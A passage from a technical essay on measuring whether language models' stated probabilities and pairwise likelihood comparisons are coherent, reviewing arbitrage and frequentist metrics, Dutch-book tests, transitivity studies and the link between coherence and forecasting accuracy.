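The *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee if the model's probabilities were prices in a market where traders can move the price. A trader who moves the price of a claim from a to p earns ln(p / a) if the claim is true and ln((1 − p) / (1 − a)) if it is false, so the trader profits only by moving the price closer to the truth. Paleka and colleagues chose this kind of market because a bookmaker with fixed prices would lose an unlimited amount on even the smallest contradiction.

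For the negation check, let a be the stated probability of A and b the stated probability of "not A". The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which are coherent, and earns

- ln(p / a) + ln(p / (1 − b)) if A happens
- ln((1 − p) / (1 − a)) + ln((1 − p) / b) if it doesn't

The guaranteed profit is largest when these two amounts are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives

V = −2 ln[ √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ]

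With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the square roots are √0.20 ≈ 0.447 and √0.30 ≈ 0.548. They add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.010. The trader lowers the price of A from 50% to about 45% and the price of "not A" from 60% to about 55%, and earns 0.010 whether or not A happens.

Paleka and colleagues used this case to set the pass mark, so a tuple fails if its guaranteed profit is 0.01 or more. Answers of 50% and 51% give a profit of only 0.0001, so they pass. Answers of 89% and 1% give 0.057, more than five times the profit from 50% and 60%, so the two pairs no longer count as equally bad.

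The *frequentist metric* compares the contradiction with sampling noise. Imagine a forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world who runs it 400 times for each question and reports how often the event occurs. Such a forecaster's answers would contradict each other slightly by chance. For negation, the metric is

|a + b − 1| / √( a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) )

with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. A tuple fails if the result exceeds 0.129, a gap that the imagined forecaster would produce only about 1% of the time. Answers of 50% and 60% score 0.143 and fail, while 50% and 59% score 0.128 and just pass.

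The same tolerance applies to the checks on order. If a model gives 55% to an event and 47% to a broader event that includes it, the order is wrong, but the answers pass under both metrics. The published failure rates for the consequence check therefore understate how often models get the order wrong, although noise would account for some of the smaller reversals.

### What the checks found

The published results are dated because they cover models from 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini was among the best models that reason at length before answering. The other column in the table comes from a longer-range test. Paleka and colleagues generated 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. They built 3,000 tuples from these questions and ran GPT-4o on them, with instructions to reason first. The figures are the shares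 of tuples that failed under the arbitrage metric.

| Check | o1-mini, questions from forecasting sites | GPT-4o, questions for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 7% |
| And | 24% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 36% |
| AndOr | 65% | 46% |
| But | 60% | 58% |
| Cond | 41% | 66% |
| CondCond | 30% | 65% |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 35% |

Both models did best on the consequence and conjunction ("and") checks, which have the most ordinal content. This is partly because these checks are inequalities, which leave room for error, unlike equations. But that can't be the whole explanation, since the "or" check also consists of inequalities and o1-mini failed it twice as often as the "and" check.

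Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

Later studies mostly support the impression that models are better at ordering probabilities than at making them add up. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results from the same tests on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after it was trained to forecast. The average arbitrage violation fell by 75% on the conjunction check and by 67% on the consequence check. Across all the checks it fell by only 15%, and on the negation check it rose.

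A stronger forecaster also gave probabilities that didn't add up to 1. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a news search on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. For each question they generated its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of nested events, such as a candidate winning by at least 1% and by at least 5%. The mean squared error in the sums was 0.047 for negation pairs, equivalent to a miss of about 22 percentage points, and 0.224 for the sets of alternatives, or about 47 points. The measure for nested events, which counts only reversals of the required order, was 0.019. The reversals seem to have been much smaller than the errors in the sums, although the figures aren't in the same units and squaring gives large misses extra weight.

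*OptimismBench* (2026) includes an ordinal test of whether a model ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A. In English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did; Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. All five did much worse on another ordinal test, in which a probability should move steadily in one direction as a "dose" increases. They reversed the expected order 28% to 33% of the time. A reversal is incoherent if one event logically includes the other, as "at least 1%" includes "at least 5%". If the expected order depends instead on how the world works, a reversal may reflect a mistaken but coherent belief.

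Larger models aren't always better at putting probabilities in the right order. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) examined the probabilities that models assign to words, rather than the ones they state in an answer. Given a specific fact and a broader consequence of it, smaller models were more likely than larger ones to give the consequence the higher probability, as logic requires.

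### Testing all the answers at once

A set of separate checks can miss a contradiction that involves many answers. Andrews and Sarkar instead test every answer in a set together, by computing the best Dutch book against all of them. The computer chooses a stake for each event, negative for a bet against it, to

- maximise the bettor's profit in whichever atom is worst for the bettor
- subject to the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most $1

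A bet with stake s on an event with stated probability p earns s(1 − p) in the atoms where the event happens and loses sp in the others. The bettor's profit in an atom is the sum of these amounts over all the bets, which is linear in the stakes, so the problem is a linear program.

By de Finetti's theorem, the best guaranteed profit is zero exactly when the answers are coherent. Andrews stresses that if the profit is zero, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent. The profit is also the smallest distance within which one distribution can match all the answers. A profit of 0.02 means that even the best-fitting distribution differs from at least one answer by two percentage points.

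Andrews and Sarkar applied this to stock returns, where the logical relations between events are certain. They drew 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 dates in the second half of 2025. For each, they gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of one, but not the company's name. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or above 1. These ranges are the atoms, and the researchers asked about all 14 events that can be built from them, each in a separate session. Across all variations, they collected 365,100 answers.

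None of the 15 models was fully coherent. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. For the Mistral model, any single distribution would miss at least one of the 14 answers by about 20 percentage points on average. On 48 of the 100 stock-days, an opponent could still guarantee a profit of at least 0.1 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B. Rounding could explain at most a twentieth of that amount.

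One of the worst cases for GPT-OSS-120B shows what ranks can miss. The model gave these probabilities:

- return between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- return between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- return between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so its probability should be the sum of theirs, 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes 1.1 cents whatever happens. The order of the three answers, with the wide range above both of its parts, is still valid, because probabilities of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.80 are coherent and would produce the same ranking.

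An auditor could expose the problem without asking for numbers, by having the model compare each range with a win in a 100-ticket lottery. If its comparisons matched its stated probabilities, the model would rate the range from −1 to 0 as less likely than a win with 41 tickets, and the range from 0 to 1 as less likely than a win with 39. Those answers imply that the full range from −1 to 1 is less likely than a win with 80 tickets, but the model would contradict this by rating it as more likely than a win with 81.

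### Joint events, stray remarks and distant dates

Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when they asked about events together. They showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks and asked about each stock separately, then added 16 questions about both, such as whether both returns would fall below −1. The added questions raised the average guaranteed profit by 0.0024, which is more than the total profit in the single-stock test.

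Adding questions can only raise the measure, so the researchers also compared sets of the same size, each with four questions about one stock and four joint questions. In the linked sets, the joint questions covered every way a single event could happen, and so fixed its probability. In the other sets, they were spread over different events. The guaranteed profit was higher for the linked sets, by 0.001 with two stocks and by 0.002 with two days.

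Irrelevant remarks made a larger difference. The researchers added a note from the user, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the seven notes made the answers significantly less coherent, some by a factor of ten. In one of the worst, the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. In the basic test, 95% of the model's answers were the same on all five runs, so random variation wasn't the main cause of its incoherence.

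A remark like this doesn't necessarily change the order of the answers. If it pulled every answer halfway towards 70%, then 20% would become 45% and 80% would become 75%. The two answers would still be in the right order, but they would add up to 120% instead of 100%. Ranks would be the fairer test of such a model if the remark moved all its answers in the same way.

The researchers also asked questions that nobody can score for years, about the stock's return on one trading day two, five or ten years later, assuming that the company was still listed. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, respectively. All three are more than three times the next-day figure, but incoherence didn't grow between two years and ten. The domain is narrow, since the model was still placing a scaled return into four ranges, and results might differ for forecasts about wars or technologies.

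### Separating rewording noise from incoherence

Rewording the questions helps show whether a contradiction lies in a model's estimates or only in its answers. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) uses this method to measure both kinds of inconsistency in seven models from late 2026.

The test uses the law of total probability, the rule behind the ExpEvidence check, but with a condition that the model has to infer. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the model sees their track records but not which kind each one is. The correct probabilities are:

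- the Gazette is a careful source: 0.258
- the plant will close, given that the Gazette is careful: 0.114
- the plant will close, given that it is careless: 0.374
- the plant will close: 0.307

The last figure equals 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374. Potash asked for each probability in a separate call and compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The difference, called the residual, is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P). Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

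For 60 of the items, Potash asked every question in three wordings. If a model's estimates are coherent but its answers are noisy, the residual will scatter around zero as the wording changes. If the estimates themselves conflict, it will stay on one side of zero. The average over three wordings still contains some noise, which a correction removes:

(persistent residual)² = average of (mean residual for each case)² − σ² / 3

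Here σ² is the variance between wordings, and averaging three wordings divides it by three. If the right-hand side is negative, the estimate is zero.

| Model | Mean residual, one wording | Rewording noise (σ) | Persistent residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
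| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its implied answers by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, was the least coherent.

Gemini and GLM show why the correction matters. They have identical mean residuals and nearly identical rewording noise, but averaging over wordings removes most of GLM's incoherence and leaves much of Gemini's. An auditor who asked each question once would have judged them equally incoherent. The estimates are rough because they rest on 83 cases. The 95% interval for the persistent residual excludes zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

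The models made almost no errors when the item stated every probability and the calculation was simple. They did worst on claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words such as "usually", where the mean residual reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The persistent errors differed from item to item, so no fixed adjustment would remove them. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help, although DeepSeek used about 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol about 400.

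Some items asked what would happen if someone imposed a treatment, which is close to a counterfactual question. In one, a table showed how well batteries lasted after slow or fast charging, but technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from the better production line. When asked how likely a battery would be to last if it were charged slowly regardless of which production line it came from, DeepSeek answered 0.67, the rate among the batteries that had actually been charged slowly. Its answers to the component questions were all correct but implied 0.605, so the conflict can be detected without running the experiment. Such errors were rare, and five of the seven models made none.

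An ordinal check would miss much of what Potash measured, because it requires only that the direct answer lie between the two conditional ones, which are 0.114 and 0.374 for the textile plant. If a model got both conditional answers right, any direct answer from about 0.25 to 0.36 would pass the check and leave a residual no larger than Gemini's average.

### Systems that return only probabilities

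In September 2026 TypeSafe released Jev, a model that reads a text and returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing a reply. Such typed-decision systems are meant to be used in automatic decisions, so contradictions between their probabilities can have direct consequences.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Jev with the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 160 texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels. They asked whether each label applies, whether it does not apply, whether one of the other two applies, and which of the three is correct. This constrains the order of the probabilities. If the labels are X, Y and Z, then X can't be more likely than "not Y" or than "X or Z".

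| Test | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with the order wrong by more than five points | 8.4% | 14.5% |
| Average size of the order violation | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| Average gap between P(X) + P(not X) and one | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| Average sum for the three labels, which should be one | 1.14 | 0.71 |

As in the forecasting studies, both systems broke the additive rules by much more than the order rules. Jev's three probabilities added up to more than one for 159 of the 160 texts. On average, its probability that a label applied was about five percentage points too high. Adding the same amount to every such probability would leave their order unchanged, so comparing the labels with one another would not reveal the error.

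The results also depend on how the probability is read from the model. The figures for Qwen3.8-27B come from the probability that its next word is "yes". When the researchers asked it to write down a probability instead, the average gap for negation fell from 0.293 to 0.122. The error also changed direction, with the probabilities of a statement and its negation adding up to more than 1 instead of less.

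Li and colleagues also counted how often a system put a statement and its negation on the same side of 50%. If the system gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, this is the same as the ordinal check with a coin. Jev failed it for 32 of 480 pairs. Qwen3.8-27B failed it for 200 pairs when the researchers used its next-word probabilities and for 57 when it wrote the probability down. Comparing statements with a single reference event therefore exposed many of the negation errors that ranks alone would miss.

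*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tests whether a system's top-ranked answer stays the same when it makes a decision in steps. Jev and a smaller open system, Laya, sorted 2,500 short texts into detailed labels, such as the type of request a customer is making. They also chose among broad categories, then among the labels within each category. Multiplying the probability of a category by the probability of a label within it should give the label's direct probability. The top label differed between the two methods for 24% to 31% of texts with Jev, depending on the dataset, and for 64% to 88% with Laya.

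Much of Laya's inconsistency may be instability rather than a conflict between estimates. Listing the same options in a different order changed Laya's top label in 62% to 77% of comparisons, against 6% to 20% for Jev. The test also multiplies stated numbers, so it isn't purely ordinal. A purely ordinal version would compare two labels from the same category, whose probabilities must keep the same rank order whether or not the question assumes that category.

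Some of the remaining conflicts come from how the dataset defines its categories. When one customer asked for help paying an electricity bill, Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 100%. Asked for the broad category, it gave the highest probability to "utility" and zero to "banking". Because the dataset puts bill payments under banking, the two-step method gave "pay bill" a probability of zero. Jev probably interpreted "utility" in its everyday sense, which includes electricity, and under that reading its two answers agree.

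## Tests that ask models to compare instead of giving numbers

An auditor can get a model's ranking by asking for the probability of each event and sorting the numbers, as nearly all the tests described so far do, or by asking the model to compare events in pairs. For example, the auditor might ask, "Which is more likely, a permanent Moon settlement by 2100 or a Mars landing by 2100?"

Numbers always sort into a single order, so a ranking made from them can't contain a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. It can still break other rules, for instance by putting "A and B" above A. Direct comparisons can form cycles because the model answers each pair separately, so they give the auditor more to test. They also take more questions, since 14 events need 14 numbers but 91 comparisons to cover every pair.

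Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Always Tell Me The Odds* that language models tend to state a few common probabilities, such as 10% and 75%. Different events therefore often get the same number. If a model gives 10% to four events, the auditor has to ask for comparisons to learn how the model ranks them.

### Are comparisons easier than numbers?

The usual argument for comparisons is that people find them easier than giving numbers. The philosopher Patrick Suppes wrote in 1994 that we can realistically expect people to judge directly which of two things is more likely, but not to put numbers on the comparison. Ibeling and colleagues, who quote him, add that comparative judgements appear more reliable and more stable over time than point estimates. They present no data for this, and the argument is about people, not language models.

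*Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) similarly argues that a model may struggle to tell 85% confidence from 90% without examples of how to estimate it, but that a second question gives the model something to compare the first against. The paper's method is to ask a model which of two questions it is more confident of answering correctly, then combine many such choices into a confidence score for each question.

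Wang and colleagues found that asking models to compare probabilities worked slightly worse than asking for numbers. They used short texts, each with a premise and a possible conclusion. In one example, the premise is that a man is standing in the doorway of a building, and the conclusion that he is walking into a room has a probability of 26%. The researchers showed a model two such texts and asked which conclusion was more likely given its own premise. They asked about each pair in both orders and counted the result as a draw if the answer changed. They then combined the results into one ranking with TrueSkill, a system that rates players from their wins and losses.

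For two open reasoning models, rankings from comparisons matched human ratings of the same texts less closely (correlations of 0.64 and 0.70) than rankings from stated probabilities did (0.69 and 0.74). Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing unrelated texts is noisy and takes a model as much reasoning as estimating each probability. In a further test with GPT-4o, comparisons were more accurate when the human ratings were further apart.

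This counts against the idea that comparisons are easier for models, but it doesn't show which method suits a coherence audit. The study measured agreement with people rather than coherence, and TrueSkill produces a single order even if the comparisons it is based on contain cycles. An audit also compares closely related events, which may be easier than comparing unrelated scenes such as a man in a doorway and a dog in the snow.

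Models can also express probabilities in words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. The main problem was "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people, and varied more between models than any other expression. The models' average for "possible" is barely distinguishable from "even chance", so an auditor who accepts answers in words should exclude it.

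Petridis and colleagues also gave each model random numbers to turn into words, then asked it separately to turn the words back into numbers. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Four models, most of them small, missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Sorting verbal answers is therefore reasonable for strong models but not for the weakest. Petridis and colleagues left testing phrases such as "more likely than" to future work.

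### Telling a cycle from noise

A cycle in a single set of answers is only weak evidence that a model has no firm order. A model that chooses at random among three events produces a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. A model with a firm order that gets one answer in ten wrong still produces a cycle 9% of the time.

The auditor therefore has to ask about each pair many times and count how often the model chooses each event. Half the questions should list the events in the opposite order, since some models favour whichever option comes first. The wording should vary too, because repeating a question adds no information if the model always answers that wording the same way. Potash's correction for rewording noise also relies on varied wording.

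Researchers who study human choice have developed tests for such data, and Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, applied two of them to language models. Write P(A over B) for the probability that the model chooses A over B. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that:

if P(A over B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B over C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A over C) ≥ 1/2

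This allows errors, as long as the more frequent choices form a single order.

The other test allows the model to have several orders and use a different one on different occasions. In any fixed order of three events, at least one and at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" are true. For a *mixture of fixed orders*, the three choice probabilities must therefore satisfy

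1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

With up to five events, it is enough to check this for every group of three. Larger sets need further conditions.

Suppose an auditor asks a model to compare three events that could happen by 2060: a Mars landing (A), a permanent Moon settlement (B) and commercial fusion power (C). For each pair, the auditor asks 40 times which event is more likely, listing each event first in 20 of them. The table shows four possible results.

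| Model | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum of the three shares | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 1.65 | Noise can explain the cycle |
| 2 | 27 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 1.98 | Real cycle, which a mixture of orders can explain |
| 3 | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 2.65 | Real cycle, which no mixture can explain |
| 4 | 39 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 2.40 | No cycle, but no mixture fits either |

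A cycle is real only if all three majorities reflect real preferences. A model with no preference between two events would have only a 4% chance of choosing a given one at least 26 times out of 40, so 26 is a sensible minimum for each majority. Model 1 falls well short of that, and 21 out of 40 is hardly evidence of a preference.

Model 2 reaches the minimum for every pair, so its majorities form a real cycle. However, it could be using the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, which would give each majority about 27 of the 40 answers. Each answer would then come from a coherent ranking, even though the majorities form a cycle. In an election, voters who each have consistent preferences can likewise produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A.

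For model 3, the sum exceeds 2 by 0.65, with a standard error of about 0.09. No mixture of orders can explain that. Model 4 has no cycle, because it chooses A over C in 22 of 40 cases. But a model that used one fixed order at a time, and ranked A above B and B above C as often as model 4 does, would choose A over C in at least 38 cases. Model 4 seems to have settled answers to two comparisons but not to the third, which follows from them.

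The auditor could ask for all three comparisons in one conversation to find out whether a model like the second is switching between orders. If the model keeps to one order, the cycle will disappear. It might also disappear because the model adjusts its later answers to match the earlier ones, so this test can't replace separate questions.

### Transitivity in preferences and moral judgements

Most transitivity experiments on language models test what a model prefers rather than what it considers likely. Song and colleagues asked ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 to choose between simple gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning $4.75. They used five sets of five gambles, six ways of writing the amounts and chances, both orders of presenting each pair, and ten random seeds, which gave 60,000 choices in total.

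Half of the 600 statistical tests checked for weak stochastic transitivity and half for a mixture of fixed orders. Only 11 showed substantial evidence of a violation, ten against the mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 involved models further trained to chat or follow instructions, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. Formatting seemed to matter, since six of the 11 occurred when the question used a dollar sign and gave the chance as a percentage.

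These results are less reassuring than they look because the tests were easy to pass. The researchers added together the answers from both orders, so a model that always chose the first gamble would split every pair ten to ten. That split is well within the limits for a mixture, even though such a model has no preferences between the gambles.

Newer models did much worse in a stricter test. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used short descriptions of acts that each violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. A model had to say which of two acts was morally worse. The descriptions were in six groups, from more to less severe, and the researchers presented every pair within a group in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons for each of five models, or 60 sets in all. The researchers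 read the probability that the model's next word would be "1" or "2" instead of asking repeatedly.

| Requirement | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 36 |
| One order, followed with at least 90% probability in every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of fixed orders | 13 |

GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, meeting the first requirement in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6. Random answers would do far worse than any of these models on weak stochastic transitivity, because only 0.24% of the possible sets of answers about seven items fit a single ranking.

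Swapping the order of the two options changed the model's ranking of the principles, or which comparisons broke transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physically harming someone went from the worst violation to the second least bad. The models ran with reasoning switched off, so they might be more consistent with it on.

Differences in method explain part of the contrast with the gambling study. Song and colleagues had only 20 sampled answers per pair and counted a violation only when the evidence was strong. Wasson and colleagues had exact probabilities, so no violation could be due to sampling error, and they tested each order of presentation separately.

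Their study also shows that averaging can hide inconsistency. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture requirement. For three of those four, the averaged data ranked the principles in an order that none of the model's individual sets produced. An average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so sets that all meet the mixture requirement will still meet it when averaged, but sets that fail it can also average to a pass.

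Averaging can also create a cycle. Suppose P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(A over C) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set of answers, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. The first set fits the ranking ABC and the second fits BCA. Their averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which favor A over B, B over C and C over A. An auditor should check the answers for cycles within each wording and option order before combining them.

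### Comparisons of facts

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides the closest existing evidence about beliefs. The study gave seven open-weight models four comparison tasks. Two were factual and asked which of two US cities has the larger population and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two asked which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. The study presented every pair in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

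The researchers tested a stricter condition, *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. This should hold if each item has one fixed score in the model and every choice adds independent noise. Probabilities of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.8 for A over C violate the condition without forming a cycle, so a violation is less serious than a cycle.

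Chawla and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of answers from a model with a single noisy ranking and compared them with the real answers. In nearly every case, the real answers broke the condition by more than noise could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. The size of the excess varied widely. On city populations, it averaged 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B and 6.3 points for the smaller OLMo 3 7B.

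They then fitted a statistical model that allowed up to five orders, each with its own noise, and estimated how many orders each language model effectively needed. For city populations, three language models needed about one order, and the other four needed 2.2 to 4.9. Much of the confusion involved particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, which is 19th by population, third in two of its orders and 41st in the most common one. Groups of three cities that included Denver broke the condition 13.8% of the time, against an average of 5.7%.

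In most cases, several orders predicted the model's choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single order did. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent for populations and jokes.

Switching between orders can't be the whole explanation, though. Gemma 4 31B departed from a single noisy order on all four tasks, yet the fitted model found only one order on three of them. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate multiple orders from noise that affects several items together. The highest estimates of the number of orders are also uncertain, because in simulations the method recovered up to four orders well but five less well.

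The methods in these studies apply directly to probability, since "more likely than" must be transitive just as "better than" must. The warnings about presentation order and averaging apply too. The failure rates don't transfer, because a model may be more or less consistent about likelihood than about morality. Switching between moral rankings may also reflect real disagreement among people, which some users might want, while switching between two rankings involving Denver only shows that the model's probability judgments are inconsistent.

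These experiments test transitivity at most. Gambles, jokes and cities don't combine the way events do, so the experiments can't test the rule that if A ranks above B, then "A or C" ranks above "B or C". A model could be transitive and still violate it.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

A brief literature search in December 2026 found no study that tests a language model's own pairwise answers against the full rules of comparative probability, or that checks its conditional comparisons for coherence. Some come close. Andrews's linear program covers every implication of the probability axioms, but its inputs are stated probabilities. *JevBench* (2026), a set of coherence tests for systems that return probabilities, includes questions about each pair of options alone, but compares the numerical results. Wang and colleagues asked for conditional comparisons, but about unrelated texts,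 so the answers could not be checked against the rules linking one conditional probability to another.

A small experiment could fill the gap. Its first part needs only three possible outcomes, such as a world population in 2100 of under 9 billion, from 9 to 11 billion, or over 11 billion. These outcomes and their two-way combinations give six events to rank, which form 15 pairs. If a model ranks "over 11 billion" as likelier than "under 9 billion", then to be consistent it must also rank "at least 9 billion" as likelier than "at most 11 billion". A model that answers each question separately could easily break this rule.

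There are 32,768 ways to answer the 15 questions without ties, and only 12 are coherent. Six of the questions are easy because they compare an event with one of its own parts. A model that got those right and guessed the other nine would pass 12 times in 512, or 2.3% of the time. Its chance of passing would be about ten times higher with a sorted ranking, because sorting removes the cycles.

In the second part, the researchers ask the model for six conditional comparisons. The model judges which is likelier in each pair among "a Moon settlement", "a Moon settlement given a Mars landing" and "a Moon settlement given no Mars landing", then does the same with the two events swapped. Without ties, only two of the 64 possible sets of answers are coherent. Either each event makes the other more likely or each makes the other less likely, and in both cases the unconditional probability lies between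 the two conditional ones.

Asking all 21 questions 20 times in each order would take 840 answers per topic. Ten topics would need 8,400 answers per model, not many more than the 6,000 that Song and colleagues collected. For each order of presentation, the researchers would check whether the majority answers are coherent and whether the choice frequencies fit a mixture of coherent rankings. For the first part, the mixture check is a linear program with only 12 unknown weights, whereas Wasson and colleagues needed 5,040. In the second part, a model that switches between the two coherent patterns must favour each pattern at the same rate across all six comparisons.

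The researchers should also ask the model for the probability of each event. They could then see whether its comparisons are more coherent than the ranking implied by those probabilities, which would directly test Suppes's argument on language models.

Testing what Scott's cancellation axiom adds to de Finetti's axioms would require at least five outcomes. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) restates the five-atom counterexample to de Finetti's conjecture, and researchers could ask a model to make the four comparisons in it. However, some probability distributions make all four exact ties. Noise alone could produce the contradiction if the model's estimates are close to one of these distributions, but it would take a large error if they are far from all of them. This test would therefore need many more repetitions than the other two.

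## Whether more coherent models are more accurate

A coherence audit would be much more useful if coherence were a sign of accuracy. Researchers can measure both on questions whose outcomes are known. If more coherent models are also more accurate on those questions, an auditor might trust coherent answers about human extinction or the year 2100, where nobody can measure accuracy. Paleka and colleagues hypothesise that the link will extend to longer time horizons and smarter forecasters. That trust would be justified only if the link is real on the scored questions and its cause is also present on the unscorable ones.

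### Comparing one model with another

Paleka and colleagues compared 14 forecasters on questions from forecasting sites and 12 on questions made from news articles. Some forecasters were the same language model with and without step-by-step reasoning. For each check, the researchers correlated a forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

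| Check | Arbitrage metric, sites | Arbitrage metric, news | Frequentist metric, sites | Frequentist metric, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
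| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The two checks on chains of conditional probabilities, Cond and CondCond, predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Most of the other checks did so on one set at best. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check were, if anything, slightly less accurate. This may be because a model can pass the check by answering 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues point out that this strategy satisfies the negation, paraphrase and ExpEvidence checks. All three predicted accuracy poorly on the news questions.

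These figures are imprecise because there were so few forecasters. Even if we treat all 14 as independent, the 95% interval for the combined figure of 0.62 runs from about 0.13 to 0.87. The interval for −0.36 runs from about −0.77 to 0.27, so the negative sign may be due to chance.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship in their stock-return test. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between arbitrage profit and Brier score was 0.91. But accuracy varied much less than coherence. The models' Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, while the largest arbitrage profit was about 100 times the smallest.

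The task may explain much of this correlation. Suppose scaled returns fall into the four ranges with probabilities of 12%, 38%, 38% and 12%. A forecaster who knows nothing about any particular stock and always states these frequencies would have an expected Brier score of about 0.195, averaged over the 14 events, which is roughly the best model's score. Daily returns are very hard to predict, so a model does well here mainly by staying close to the usual frequencies, and erratic answers make it both less coherent and less accurate. A model can't do this on a question about extinction, which has no usual frequencies.

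Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy when models share a misconception. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test based on common false claims. A model that has learned a popular error may repeat it however the question is worded.

### Comparing one answer with another

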